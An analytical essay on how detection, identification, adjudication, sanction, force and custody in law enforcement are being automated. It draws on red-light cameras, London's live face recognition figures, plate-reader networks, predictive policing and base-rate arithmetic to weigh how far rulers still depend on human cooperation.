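# The order in which surveillance, legal decisions and physical force are being automated

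## The enforcement chain and what counts as automating a link

Enforcing a rule means noticing a possible breach, finding out who was responsible, deciding what should follow and carrying out that decision, even if the person resists. Police officers, clerks, judges and prison guards have traditionally done all of this. Cameras, databases and algorithms now do part of it, most visibly on the roads, where a machine can photograph an offence, look up the number plate and print the fine.

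The amount of enforcement work that still needs people matters politically as well as financially, because people can refuse to do it. A government cannot enforce a ban on demonstrations if nobody is willing to make arrests. If machines do the work instead, rulers may depend less on the cooperation of officials, police and soldiers. The size of that change depends on which parts of the work machines do, and on what it means for a machine to do them.

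### From three stages to six links

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues' *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) provides one of the standard divisions of law enforcement into stages: surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance covers everything that detects a crime, from an eyewitness report to a radar gun, and ends with the finding that a crime may have occurred. Analysis runs from identifying the suspect through any trial to the verdict and sentence. Action means carrying out the sentence, which could be public shaming, a ticket, a GPS bracelet, prison or execution. The paper defines automated law enforcement as any computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that a crime has happened or is about to happen, and then responds, even if only by warning the person or alerting an agency.

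That division suits their argument that whoever automates one stage should preserve human inefficiency in another. But it is too coarse to show where people remain indispensable, because it would count both a machine that posts a ticket and a machine that drags a man out of his house as automated action. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that much of the automation involves milder penalties, but add that autonomous weapons have been in use since the Cold War.

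A finer division gives an enforcement chain of six links:

- Detection: noticing that someone may have broken a rule.
- Identification: establishing which person is involved.
- Decision, or adjudication: settling whether this person broke the rule and what follows.
- Sanction: the consequence imposed, such as a fine, a benefit cut, a ban or detention.
- Physical force: acting on a person's body or blocking their movement, which includes killing, dispersing, seizing and holding.
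- Custody: keeping a person confined or under continuous restriction over time.

Identification needs its own link because a machine can detect a breach without identifying who committed it. A camera above a square can register a thousand people at a banned rally and identify none of them. A machine can also identify people without detecting a breach, as a plate reader at a toll gate does with drivers who have done nothing wrong. A false detection means someone is accused of an act that never took place, while a false identification means the wrong person is accused of a real one. Hartzog and colleagues place the identifying of suspects under analysis but also list identification among the things that automated surveillance can capture, so in their scheme it falls partly under surveillance and partly under analysis.

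Custody differs from force mainly in how long it lasts and the kind of labour it needs. An arrest may be over in minutes, and it needs strength when the person is most likely to resist. Confinement can last for years and consists largely of watching, locking and feeding. A GPS bracelet automates some of the watching, but someone still has to fasten it and come if the wearer cuts it off. Detention involves three links: the order to detain is a sanction, taking the person to the cell is force, and keeping them there is custody.

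Prediction means estimating who is likely to break a rule or oppose the authorities. It comes before the chain because nothing has happened yet to enforce against. Few cases go through all six links. Most fines, for example, never lead to detention.

### A red-light camera, link by link

Baltimore's red-light cameras show how the links fit together, and where a machine's part in them stops.

Detection is entirely mechanical. The City of Baltimore's *Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System (ATVES)* explains that sensors connected to the traffic signal trigger the camera when a vehicle enters on red, and the camera records the vehicle before the junction and again inside it. These systems often allow a grace period of a tenth or a fifth of a second, according to Hartzog and colleagues.

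The machine identifies a car by its number plate, which leads to the registered owner's name and address. It does not identify the driver, so the law holds the owner liable. In Syracuse, New York, the city's *Red Light Camera Facts* (2025) states that the fine goes to the owner, who should make sure that anyone borrowing the car obeys the traffic laws. In Baltimore, an owner who was not driving has to request a court hearing and supply a letter saying so.

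Programmes differ most in how they decide cases. Hartzog and colleagues sketch a system in which software retrieves the driving record, adjudicates the case and mails the citation, with only a cursory look from an official. New Rochelle, New York, requires more. Under the statute in the legal database Counsel Stack, a technician employed by the city inspects the images and swears a certificate, which is prima facie evidence, meaning that it stands unless someone rebuts it. When Baltimore relaunched its speed cameras, the programme's manager told Police Magazine that contractor staff, transport officials and finally a police officer would check each ticket. Once the citation is issued, an owner who does not pay, ask for a review or contest it in time has legally admitted liability. A judge hears the case only if the owner requests a trial.

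The sanction is a $75 civil fine, with no effect on the driving licence. If the owner does not pay, the state's Motor Vehicle Administration may refuse or suspend the car's registration. A flag on the vehicle's record blocks renewal until the owner clears the debt. This second consequence comes close to a self-executing sanction, which takes effect through a system the person depends on, without an official acting in the individual case.

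Speed-camera enforcement involves no physical force. An owner who ignores every letter eventually loses the right to drive the car, but nothing physically prevents them from driving it. In its *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026), the Maryland Department of Legislative Services counted more than 18,000 vehicles that received at least one more speed-camera citation after their registration had expired. Getting such a car off the road takes an officer to stop it or a truck to tow it. The owner isn't taken into custody for the violation either, because it is civil.

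Hartzog and colleagues write that, for some crimes, people are no longer needed to detect the offence, identify the offender or impose the punishment. A traffic camera fine can work this way up to the point where the notice reaches the vehicle's owner.

### Degrees of automation

Between an officer with a pen and a system that nobody watches lie many intermediate arrangements. Researchers on human–machine systems have a vocabulary for them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, and they measure the degree on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. The US aviation regulator lists the levels in short form in a chapter of its design standard,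 the FAA's *Automation* (2003). For a traffic fine they might look like this:

| Level | What the machine does | A traffic fine at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer watches the junction and writes the ticket |
| 2 | Sets out every option | Software lists all the offences the officer could charge |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software lists the two or three that fit the images |
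| 4 | Suggests one option | Software proposes a red-light charge and a $75 fine |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The citation goes out when an officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The citation goes out after a day unless an officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | The office receives a notice of each citation sent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person on request | The office can look up any citation |
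| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it judges this necessary | The office hears only of cases that the software rates as unusual |
| 10 | Acts on its own | Citations go out and no one in the office follows them |

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, in which a person formally decides with the machine's output as advice. If an officer does nothing, a fine is stopped at level 5 but goes through at level 6. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to go no further than level 4.

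A single figure for a whole system can mislead, because each stage has its own level. A red-light camera system with a human check operates at or near level 10 when acquiring images and at level 5 when choosing an action, and it may print and post the letter with hardly any supervision. Hartzog and colleagues suggest similar levels for traffic enforcement, modelled on the scale car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. Their variables include whether people watch, analyse or review, whether the process runs at machine speed, and whether anyone is physically present.

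The ten levels have two drawbacks for studying enforcement. Across the whole chain, sanction, force and custody all fall under execution, so the scheme does not distinguish posting a letter from breaking down a door. The levels also record a person's formal role but not how the person carries it out, so an officer who studies each video for ten minutes and one who clicks through a queue are both at level 5.

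### Three measures that can disagree

Three cruder measures help with the second drawback: the hours of human work a link takes per case, the share of cases that no person looks at, and whether the outcome would still occur if the people at that link declined to act (the refusal test).

Suppose that a clerk once needed fifteen minutes to prepare a fine by hand. Software now prepares the fines, and the clerk approves 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Human time per case has fallen 99.6 percent, from 0.25 hours to 0.001, so the link is almost wholly automated by that measure. But a person still looks at every case, so the link is not automated at all when measured by the share of cases that no one looks at. If the law requires approval, the link also still depends on people under the refusal test, because no fines go out when the clerk stops clicking. It depends on far fewer people than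 before, since one clerk now handles as many fines as 250 once did.

The agency could then change one setting so that any fine left waiting for a day is sent automatically. The clerk's work, the hours and the share of unseen cases would all stay the same. But the result of the refusal test would reverse, because the clerk could no longer hold up the fines by refusing to process them.

The refusal test covers everyone who could do the job, because an agency can quickly replace a single clerk who refuses. The result also depends on how long the refusal lasts. If clerks stop approving fines, the fines stop within the hour, but technicians who stop servicing the cameras might not be missed for weeks.

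Baltimore once had something close to the imaginary clerk. In 2012 a motorist named Doty received a speeding ticket for a car that was stopped at a red light, and the city's three-second video clip showed it motionless, according to Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012). The contractor said every citation passed a two-step review, in which an officer had to swear that the vehicle was travelling at least 12 mph over the limit. The police also said one officer could review as many as 1,200 citations in a day, which leaves 24 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift. Vermont Public's *Video speed camera nabs car sitting at red light* (2012), citing the Baltimore Sun, noted that this was the seventh false speed reading from the city's cameras and the first for a stationary car. A police spokesman blamed a "perfect storm of errors", the ABA Journal reported.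 Maryland's speed-camera law, as published by the Maryland General Assembly, now counts an image of a stopped vehicle as an "erroneous violation".

An approval that almost never changes the machine's result is a nominal review. Doty's ticket shows that a sworn check can miss an obvious mistake, but not how often reviewers changed the result. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services found that fewer than 4 percent of recorded speed-camera violations ended in dismissal, but a rate that low could reflect either accurate cameras or inattentive reviewers. An auditor could find out which by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers would probably miss some because, according to the FAA standard, people who work with automated aids tend to accept the output without cross-checking it (automation bias).

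Officials often describe automation by whichever measure is convenient. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the government called its speed cameras a fully automated system of control and sanction, though the same reply says that the national processing centre in Rennes includes a unit staffed by police officers. The description may be fair if it refers to the labour each fine requires, but it does not establish whether the fines would continue if those officers stopped work.

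### Automated, remote-controlled and merely computerised

Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, distinguish digitisation, which turns information into a form that computers can read, from automation, which reduces or removes the human role in a process. Much of what people call automation in policing is digitisation. A police force that scans its paper files has digitised them, but it has automated very little if officers still search the files, compare the names and decide whom to visit. A speed gun automates one step, the measuring of speed, and the officer holding it usually does the rest.

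Remote control moves the person away from the scene but keeps the human role. The pilot of an armed drone may sit a thousand miles from the target, but if the drone fires only on the pilot's command, the pilot can prevent the shot by refusing. This is a reason to treat physical presence, one of the variables that Hartzog and colleagues propose, separately from the degree of automation. Many machines combine remote control with automation, such as a drone that steers itself but waits for a remote human command to shoot.

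A robot's physical form also doesn't show which link it automates. Hartzog and colleagues open their article with the K5, a 300-pound security robot from the Californian company Knightscope that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute. Knightscope meant it to patrol shopping malls, collect data and alert the police. The K5 automates detection and some identification, while any force would come from the officers who responded.

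### The argument in four premises

One argument about automation and political power uses the order in which machines take over the links to say how long rulers will go on needing people. It has four premises:

1. Machines already do most of the work of detection and identification.
2. Decisions and sanctions are following.
3. Physical force lags behind.
4. Rulers need human cooperation as long as any indispensable link depends on people who can refuse.

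Human cooperation means the willingness of officials, police, soldiers and technicians to do what enforcement requires of them. The argument concludes from the four premises that a ruler can do without this cooperation only once force is automated. Until machines can seize, disperse and hold people without human help, a ruler has to persuade or pay someone to do it, and that person may refuse. The argument calls force the last link because it expects machines to take it over last, although custody comes after force in a single case.

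Hartzog and colleagues describe a pressure that would produce such an order. Automated surveillance collects far more information than people can examine, so an agency has a reason to automate the analysis. Automated analysis then flags far more violations than officers can pursue, so the agency must either ignore offences it knows about or automate the response too.

The fourth premise depends mostly on the word "indispensable". A link is indispensable if the rule would go unenforced without it, and this can vary from rule to rule. A city can collect a $75 fine without force if the owner pays on receiving the letter, but it needs force to clear a square of people who have decided to stay. Force sets the date only if it is the last link that machines take over and the rules on which a ruler's position depends can't be enforced without it.

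## Detecting and identifying people by machine

The argument's first premise is that machines already do most detection and identification. London is a good place to start testing this because its Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures on its live face recognition, and two High Court judges have recently described how officers use it.

### From a face in the crowd to an alert

Live face recognition searches passing crowds for people the police already want to find. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe a procedure with five steps:

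1. Officers choose existing photographs of the people they are looking for. Software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. These templates form the watchlist.
2. A camera films a small area of street. The software finds each face that enters the area and makes a template of it.
3. The software compares the new template with those on the watchlist and calculates a score for how similar they are.
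4. If a score passes a preset threshold, the system sends an alert. If none does, it deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen.
5. Specially trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether the match is plausible and what to do about it.

Templates work because developers train a neural network on many photographs, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a wanted man's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a passer-by's is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A common similarity score multiplies the templates number by number and adds the results, which gives 0.96 here. A second passer-by with the template (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48. At a threshold of 0.9, only the first passer-by sets off an alert, while at 0.4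 both do. A low threshold finds more wanted people whose photographs are old or badly lit, but it also flags more strangers who resemble them.

Officers sometimes question a person even when they doubt the software's match. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker walking near London Bridge, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He later challenged the Met's revised policy in court and lost.

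### What the error figures count

The Met's totals for 2025 come from three sources. The number of false alerts is the force's own count, published in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The number of faces is from South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The number of arrests is from Garbett (2026), *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, a report by a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the system. South West Londoner gives a lower arrest figure, 1,010. The table also includes the Met's trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and a trial at London railway stations, from Carter (2026), *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition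 In London trial*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all of 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 12 | About 3 | 1,130 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | About 2 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | About 2 | 0 |

The stations trial shows that a low rate of false alerts per face can be a poor measure of how well a system works. The trial had about as few false alerts per million faces as Croydon did, yet it led to no arrests. Partway through, after 330,000 faces, the system had produced no correct alerts, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Very few people who walk past a camera are on the watchlist, and a system that never sent an alert would have a false alert rate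 of zero.

For a person who has just been stopped, the share of alerts that are false is a better guide to the chance of a mistake than the share of faces scanned. South West Londoner reports that 0.56 percent of the Met's alerts in 2025 were false, which implies about 2,100 alerts. The same 12 mistakes therefore amount to one in 290,000 faces but about one in 180 alerts. Both rates are low. In 2020, 87.5 percent of alerts were false, but the Met deployed the system only three times that year, and seven false alerts out of eight would produce that figure.

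A correct alert often identifies someone who has committed no new offence. Garbett counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action, nearly as many as they arrested. Only 12 alerts were false, so most of these people must have been correctly matched. The watchlist includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop to check that they are obeying their conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The machine identified these people, but officers had to detect any breach. In one case the force describes, a camera in Lewisham identified a man whose court order banned him from hiding his browsing history, and a check on his browsing then showed that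 he was using a private browser.

Garbett notes that eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on who walked past the cameras. If two in five passers-by were Black and everyone ran the same risk, chance would produce eight or more about once in 80 such years, or about once in 18 if half were Black. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because people tend to match others who look like them.

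### Misses and laboratory tests

Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the Met's cameras without setting off an alert. Laboratory tests can measure such misses because the testers know who is in the database. The US standards agency NIST runs the best-known tests. Each algorithm searches a large collection of faces for the person in a photograph, and NIST counts how often it misses someone who is there. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST holds the false positive rate constant. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* describes a version of the test that sets this rate at three in 1,000 searches.

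In July 2024 an algorithm from NEC, the Japanese company that supplies the Met, missed 0.15 percent of people at a false positive rate of one in 1,000 searches, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The technology has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competing supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in NIST's largest test, a search among 12 million identities, and had cut its errors in matching visa photographs with border photographs by more than 40 percent in a year.

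At one false positive per 1,000 searches, the Met's 3.5 million scans would have produced 3,500 false alerts. They produced only 12, partly because the watchlist is short. If each comparison has a small chance *p* of a false match, a search against *N* people has a chance of roughly *N* × *p*. A watchlist of 15,000 is 800 times shorter than a database of 12 million, so at the same threshold the scans would produce about four false alerts instead of 3,500. Accuracy against a short list is therefore a poor guide to accuracy if police searched every passer-by against the whole population.

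Misses are also more likely on the street than in a laboratory. When NIST tested face recognition algorithms in 2018, the best ones missed fewer than 0.2 percent of people in good portraits. But in at least 10 percent of images, where the person had aged or the picture was poor, true matches were so weak that they looked like false positives and a human had to judge them. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but street cameras still film people at poor angles, such as when they are looking down at their phones.

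### Following a car by its number plate

A plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, converts the characters on its plate into text and stores them with the time, the place and the picture. It can check the plate against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alert the police, much as the Met's system checks faces. The Met deletes the templates of people who do not match, but plate networks usually keep records of every car for a time, which allows police to reconstruct movements.

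Suppose a plate reader on a bridge records a car at 8:02, one outside a clinic records it at 8:19, and the reader on the bridge records it again at 11:40. An officer who types in the plate number sees all three records in order and can infer that the driver probably spent the morning near the clinic. Several months of records can show where the car is usually parked at night and which other cars regularly travel with it. An officer can also search by place and time, for example to find vehicles that passed two burgled houses on the nights of the burglaries. Officers can do this without following anyone or having suspected the driver when the readers took the pictures. Like Baltimore's red-light cameras, the network identifies cars but not their drivers.

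Flock Safety, a private US company, has built the largest network of license plate readers to have drawn public attention. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that its cameras are in more than 6,000 US cities and connect to national police databases, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Those databases are often out of date, so officers can pursue the wrong person even when a camera reads the plate correctly. Police must record a reason for each search of Flock's data, but the paper reports that many of the reasons are too vague for an auditor to use.

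These cameras need no one to watch the road, but people still decide whether to fund and run them, and some local councils have voted against them. In November 2026 the city council of Bath, Maine, voted 8–1 to ban plate readers, and Ventura, California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 Flock cameras, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), an issue of a daily digest of surveillance news. According to the same issue, four officers had resigned or faced charges for misusing plate data. In Plymouth, police unplugged their Flock cameras after the council voted to end the contract, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

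### Reading messages and files

Long before language models existed, governments could collect far more communications than they could read, so they relied on keyword searches and metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Metadata remains valuable, and Crow's Nest reports that the US immigration agency ICE has paid AT&T millions of dollars for phone records. Keyword searches are easier to evade. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, because censors searched for the real date.

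A language model can search messages by meaning. An analyst can ask for every message that arranges a gathering, in any language, and the model can pick out "same place as last time, bring the others", even though it contains no suspicious words. It can also extract names and places from thousands of files, match spellings of a name across alphabets, and summarize one person's contacts. Each of these tasks used to require someone who knew the language and the case.

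Machine screening saves a lot of labour. An analyst who spends 10 seconds on each message needs about 2,800 hours, or 347 eight-hour days, to read a million. If a model screens the messages first and selects one in 1,000, the analyst finishes in under three hours. No person looks at the other 999,000, and when the police are looking for unknown threats, most of the messages the model selects may be false alarms.

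In a February 2025 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug software for monitoring social media. The users also wrote what looked like sales pitches claiming that the software had sent Chinese security services reports on protests in Western countries. OpenAI could see their requests but had little means of checking whether the software worked as they claimed.

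Reading messages at scale also requires access to them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so a state needs one of those devices, a copy stored elsewhere or help from the company. Crow's Nest reports that the British government secretly issued Apple a notice about its encryption, and that a tribunal has ordered the notice disclosed. End-to-end encryption does not stop a state from reading public posts, the contents of seized phones or its own files.

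### Moscow's metro and China's informants

Sfera, the face recognition system in Moscow's metro, draws on passport records and the databases of public services. Sania and colleagues report that the authorities presented it as a way to make paying fares easier, but that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over their participation in protests. Some former protesters said police had arrested them shortly before public holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. A 2022 Russian law limits the use of biometric data but exempts law enforcement and the security services.

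In these cases, the machine finds one traveller among the crowds in a metro station and issues an alert, and a police officer then makes the arrest. Without the machine, the search would take a large number of officers with photographs.

China has the largest camera networks. In 2019 the research company IHS Markit forecast that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by 2021, more than half of them in China, though the total included private cameras in places like shops and offices. A state programme, Skynet, put cameras in the cities, and another, Sharp Eyes, extended them to villages. In some places Sharp Eyes also added human watchers by letting residents view the local cameras from home and report what they saw.

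The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on people. He says the Communist Party divides the work among the political police, ordinary police stations, neighbourhood committees, universities and state firms. They keep lists of people they consider troublesome, visit them, and recruit informants to report on them. From local records, Pei estimates that about 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population are informants, or 10 to 15 million people. He argues that technology helps this organisation but could not replace it, and that a dictatorship that bought the cameras without building the organisation would get much less from them.

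The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system in Xinjiang, fits this description. It gathers camera footage, biometric records and data about people's phones, but officials also enter reports by hand, for example that a resident has donated to a mosque. Even so, much of Pei's evidence predates language models that can read messages in bulk. Informants can hear dinner conversations that street cameras miss, but they have less of an advantage over software that reads the same people's messages.

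### Drones sent to emergency calls

Some US police departments now send drones to emergency calls, often before a patrol car can get there. US rules ordinarily require the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight, so a department that wants to fly one across a city needs special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. In *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Lipton (2026) reported in July 2026 that hundreds of departments had received this permission, which they need before starting such a programme.

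A police force with permission to fly drones may not yet have a working fleet. The police in Normal, Illinois, began with a pilot programme that sends drones only to selected calls, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In October 2025 the Met announced a trial in London in which drones stream video to officers on their way to a scene. Garbett quotes the force as saying it has no current plans to add face recognition to the drones.

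On a typical police drone flight, the autopilot handles the take-off, route and return. A person decides which calls the drone attends, takes over the controls when necessary, points the camera and tells officers on the ground what to expect. The drone does little to detect incidents, since someone has usually phoned the police already. It gives officers a better view and may save them a trip if the caller was mistaken, but it can't stop anyone from leaving unless it carries a weapon.

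### Crimes that people report

The strongest evidence against the first premise comes from ordinary crime. Police usually learn of a burglary from the householder and of an assault from the victim or a witness. If nobody reports the crime, they often never find out about it. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey of victims, people reported about 42 percent of violent crimes and 32 percent of household property crimes to the police in 2022.

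Identification is no more complete. FBI figures for the same year show that police cleared about 37 percent of the violent crimes and 12 percent of the property crimes they knew about, usually by arresting someone. Multiplying the two property rates suggests that police cleared roughly four in every 100 household property crimes. This estimate is rough because the survey and the police figures do not cover exactly the same offences. Clearing a case also takes evidence, so the low rate does not only reflect failures to identify offenders. But if machines did most of the work of detecting crimes and identifying offenders, police would presumably solve more thefts than this.

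Live face recognition does little to change how crimes are discovered, because the police must already be looking for a person before adding them to a watchlist. In the Croydon trial, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, but even in those cases officers often had to establish the breach themselves.

The Met's newer handheld system automates still less, because an officer has to notice the suspect first. Crow's Nest reports that in November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph a suspect with a phone, without the suspect's consent, and search for the face among a million custody images. The software then identifies the suspect, which once could have required a trip to the police station.

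### Applying the three measures

Measured by hours of human work, face matching and plate reading are almost wholly automated. The Croydon cameras scanned more than 470,000 people. Police made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes, so the cameras ran for about 101 hours and scanned more than one person a second. No team of officers could have compared all those faces with a watchlist. The labour of a whole deployment is harder to judge. Garbett asked how many officer hours deployments take and was told that the Met does not record them, so it is impossible to say whether the cameras produce more arrests per hour of police time than officers would make without them.

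The share of cases that no one looks at depends on whether a case is a passing face or an alert. In 2025, people looked at about 2,100 of 3.5 million faces, and software alone dealt with the other 99.9 percent or more, but officers reviewed every alert. That review may have some effect. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, perhaps because they saw the mistake or lost the person in the crowd. The Met says they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

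The Met's system still depends on people under the refusal test, because there would be no alerts if officers refused to turn out. The force switches on the Croydon cameras only when officers are present to respond, so they ran for about 101 hours in six months, or roughly 2 percent of the time. But the Met chose this rule, and the cameras could run day and night. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that staff would remotely monitor the fixed cameras in the West End while officers waited on the ground. The Met planned to have permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026. Without officers nearby, such cameras could still record where a wanted person had been, but nobody would stop that person.

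Plate readers pass the refusal test more easily. If every officer stopped work tomorrow, Flock's cameras would keep recording cars until the equipment failed or someone turned them off. Software that reads messages would also pass, as long as it had access to them and technicians kept it running. Emergency drones would not pass while they need a pilot, and the detection of ordinary crime fails as soon as victims and witnesses stop calling.

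The first premise is therefore right about most identification from faces and plates, and about breaches that a sensor can register, such as driving through a red light, but wrong about most theft and violence. Ordinary crime may be the wrong comparison for a ruler worried about opposition, because a burglary has a victim who wants the police to come and a private message criticising the government usually does not. To find such messages, a ruler has needed informants or officers willing to read other people's mail. Language models can replace more people in this work than in any other part of detection.

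## Predicting who is a threat

A watchlist contains only people the authorities have already identified, so police who want to prevent crimes and rulers who want to prevent protests have turned to software that estimates who else is likely to cause trouble. The more people the software flags, the more work enforcement takes, because someone has to decide what to do about each of them.

### Known opponents and unknown ones

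Predicting what a known opponent will do is much easier than finding an unknown one. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who want the central government to stop local officials from seizing their land. The authorities receive records of the family's train tickets, hotel bookings, messages and calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. The Yangs have tried to travel to Beijing 20 times in the past few years, but masked men seize them, often before they set off. Predicting these trips takes little skill, because a family that has tried 20 times is probably trying again when it buys another train ticket.

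Police traditionally begin with a crime or a suspect and look for evidence. *The New Surveillance Discretion* (Joh, 2016) explains that, with large databases, police can now begin with neither and find suspects by searching everyone's records for patterns of driving, buying or movement that tend to accompany crime. They may not know why a pattern accompanies crime, and many of the people who fit it may have done nothing wrong.

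### Predictive policing in America and Europe

In the 2010s, some American police forces tried to predict where crimes would happen, and others who would be involved. Joh names Santa Cruz, Seattle and New York among the cities experimenting with software that predicts locations. A typical program divides a city into small squares and ranks them by the chance of a crime during the next shift. Burglars often return to the same area within weeks, so the program ranks nearby squares higher after a burglary. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked squares.

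Evaluations of these programs have had mixed results. The developers of PredPol, the best-known one, published a controlled trial from Los Angeles in 2015. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols that followed a human analyst's predictions had no significant effect. But when the research organisation RAND tested a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, it found no significant fall in property crime. The Markup, a news site, later compared 23,631 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. A Plainfield police captain said his officers had hardly used the predictions, which makes it less likely that patrols had deterred the predicted crimes.

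Chicago's police scored people using their social networks, a technique that Joh traces to the military's analysis of insurgent groups. In 2013 their list contained the 426 people whom the software rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. RAND researchers found that three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on it. That is nearly 50 times the average rate for Chicago, so the scores had some predictive value. But the list missed more than 99 percent of the victims, and 423 of the 426 people on it were not killed. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to find suspects. Chicago abandoned the list in 2019, and Los Angeles abandoned PredPol the next year.

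Other governments have continued to predict crime. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used place-based predictions and 11 had used predictions about individuals. That August the British government announced funding for a national map meant to predict crime by 2030. In the European Union, a law that took effect in February 2025 bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. It still allows place-based predictions and software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. In June 2026 Sania and colleagues reported that Moscow's Sfera and the main predictive system in Xinjiang, in north-west China, were still expanding.

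### The arithmetic of rare threats

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose it flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10 threats (0.99 × 10) and about 10,000 innocent people (0.01 × 999,990). Only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a threat, because the base rate, meaning the share of threats in the population, is so low.

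Someone then has to find out which one. The table is based on the assumption that an officer needs eight hours to read a person's records, visit the person and write a report.

| System | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats | Officer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate both ways | About 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 80,000 |
| 99.99% accurate both ways | About 10 | About 100 | 1 in 11 | About 880 |
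| Stricter threshold: flags half of threats and 0.1% of others | 5 | About 1,000 | 1 in 200 | About 8,000 |

China had about 212 police and related security staff per 100,000 people in 2017, according to an estimate cited by UHRP (2023), a Uyghur advocacy group. At that rate, a population of a million would have 2,120 officers, and checking everyone flagged by the first system would take each of them nearly a full working week. They could do this once, but not every week while still policing the streets. Checking everyone flagged by the second system would take each officer 25 minutes.

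The same arithmetic explains why prediction works better on known opponents. Suppose the police apply the first system to 1,000 people who have protested before, of whom 100 will protest again. It flags 99 of those 100 and only nine of the other 900, so more than nine in ten flags are correct. The base rate rises as the police narrow the group they search, so the difference between identifying someone already on file and judging millions of strangers seems to be at least partly one of degree, though Anastasopoulos and Lian call it one of kind.

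### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats face a calibration dilemma because they can't avoid prediction errors and can only choose which kind to make. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold, as face recognition does. A low threshold catches more opponents, but it also leads the police to harass many innocent people, who resent it and learn that obedience will not protect them. Raising the threshold spares these people but lets real opponents organise unnoticed. The article describes governments swinging between the two errors. Its main example is China, which enforced strict covid controls, partly through health codes on people's phones, and then dropped most of them soon after protests in late 2022.

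Human checks can reduce the harm from false alarms, but alerts arrive faster than analysts can read them. Letting the software act alone avoids this backlog, but even a small error rate then affects thousands of people.

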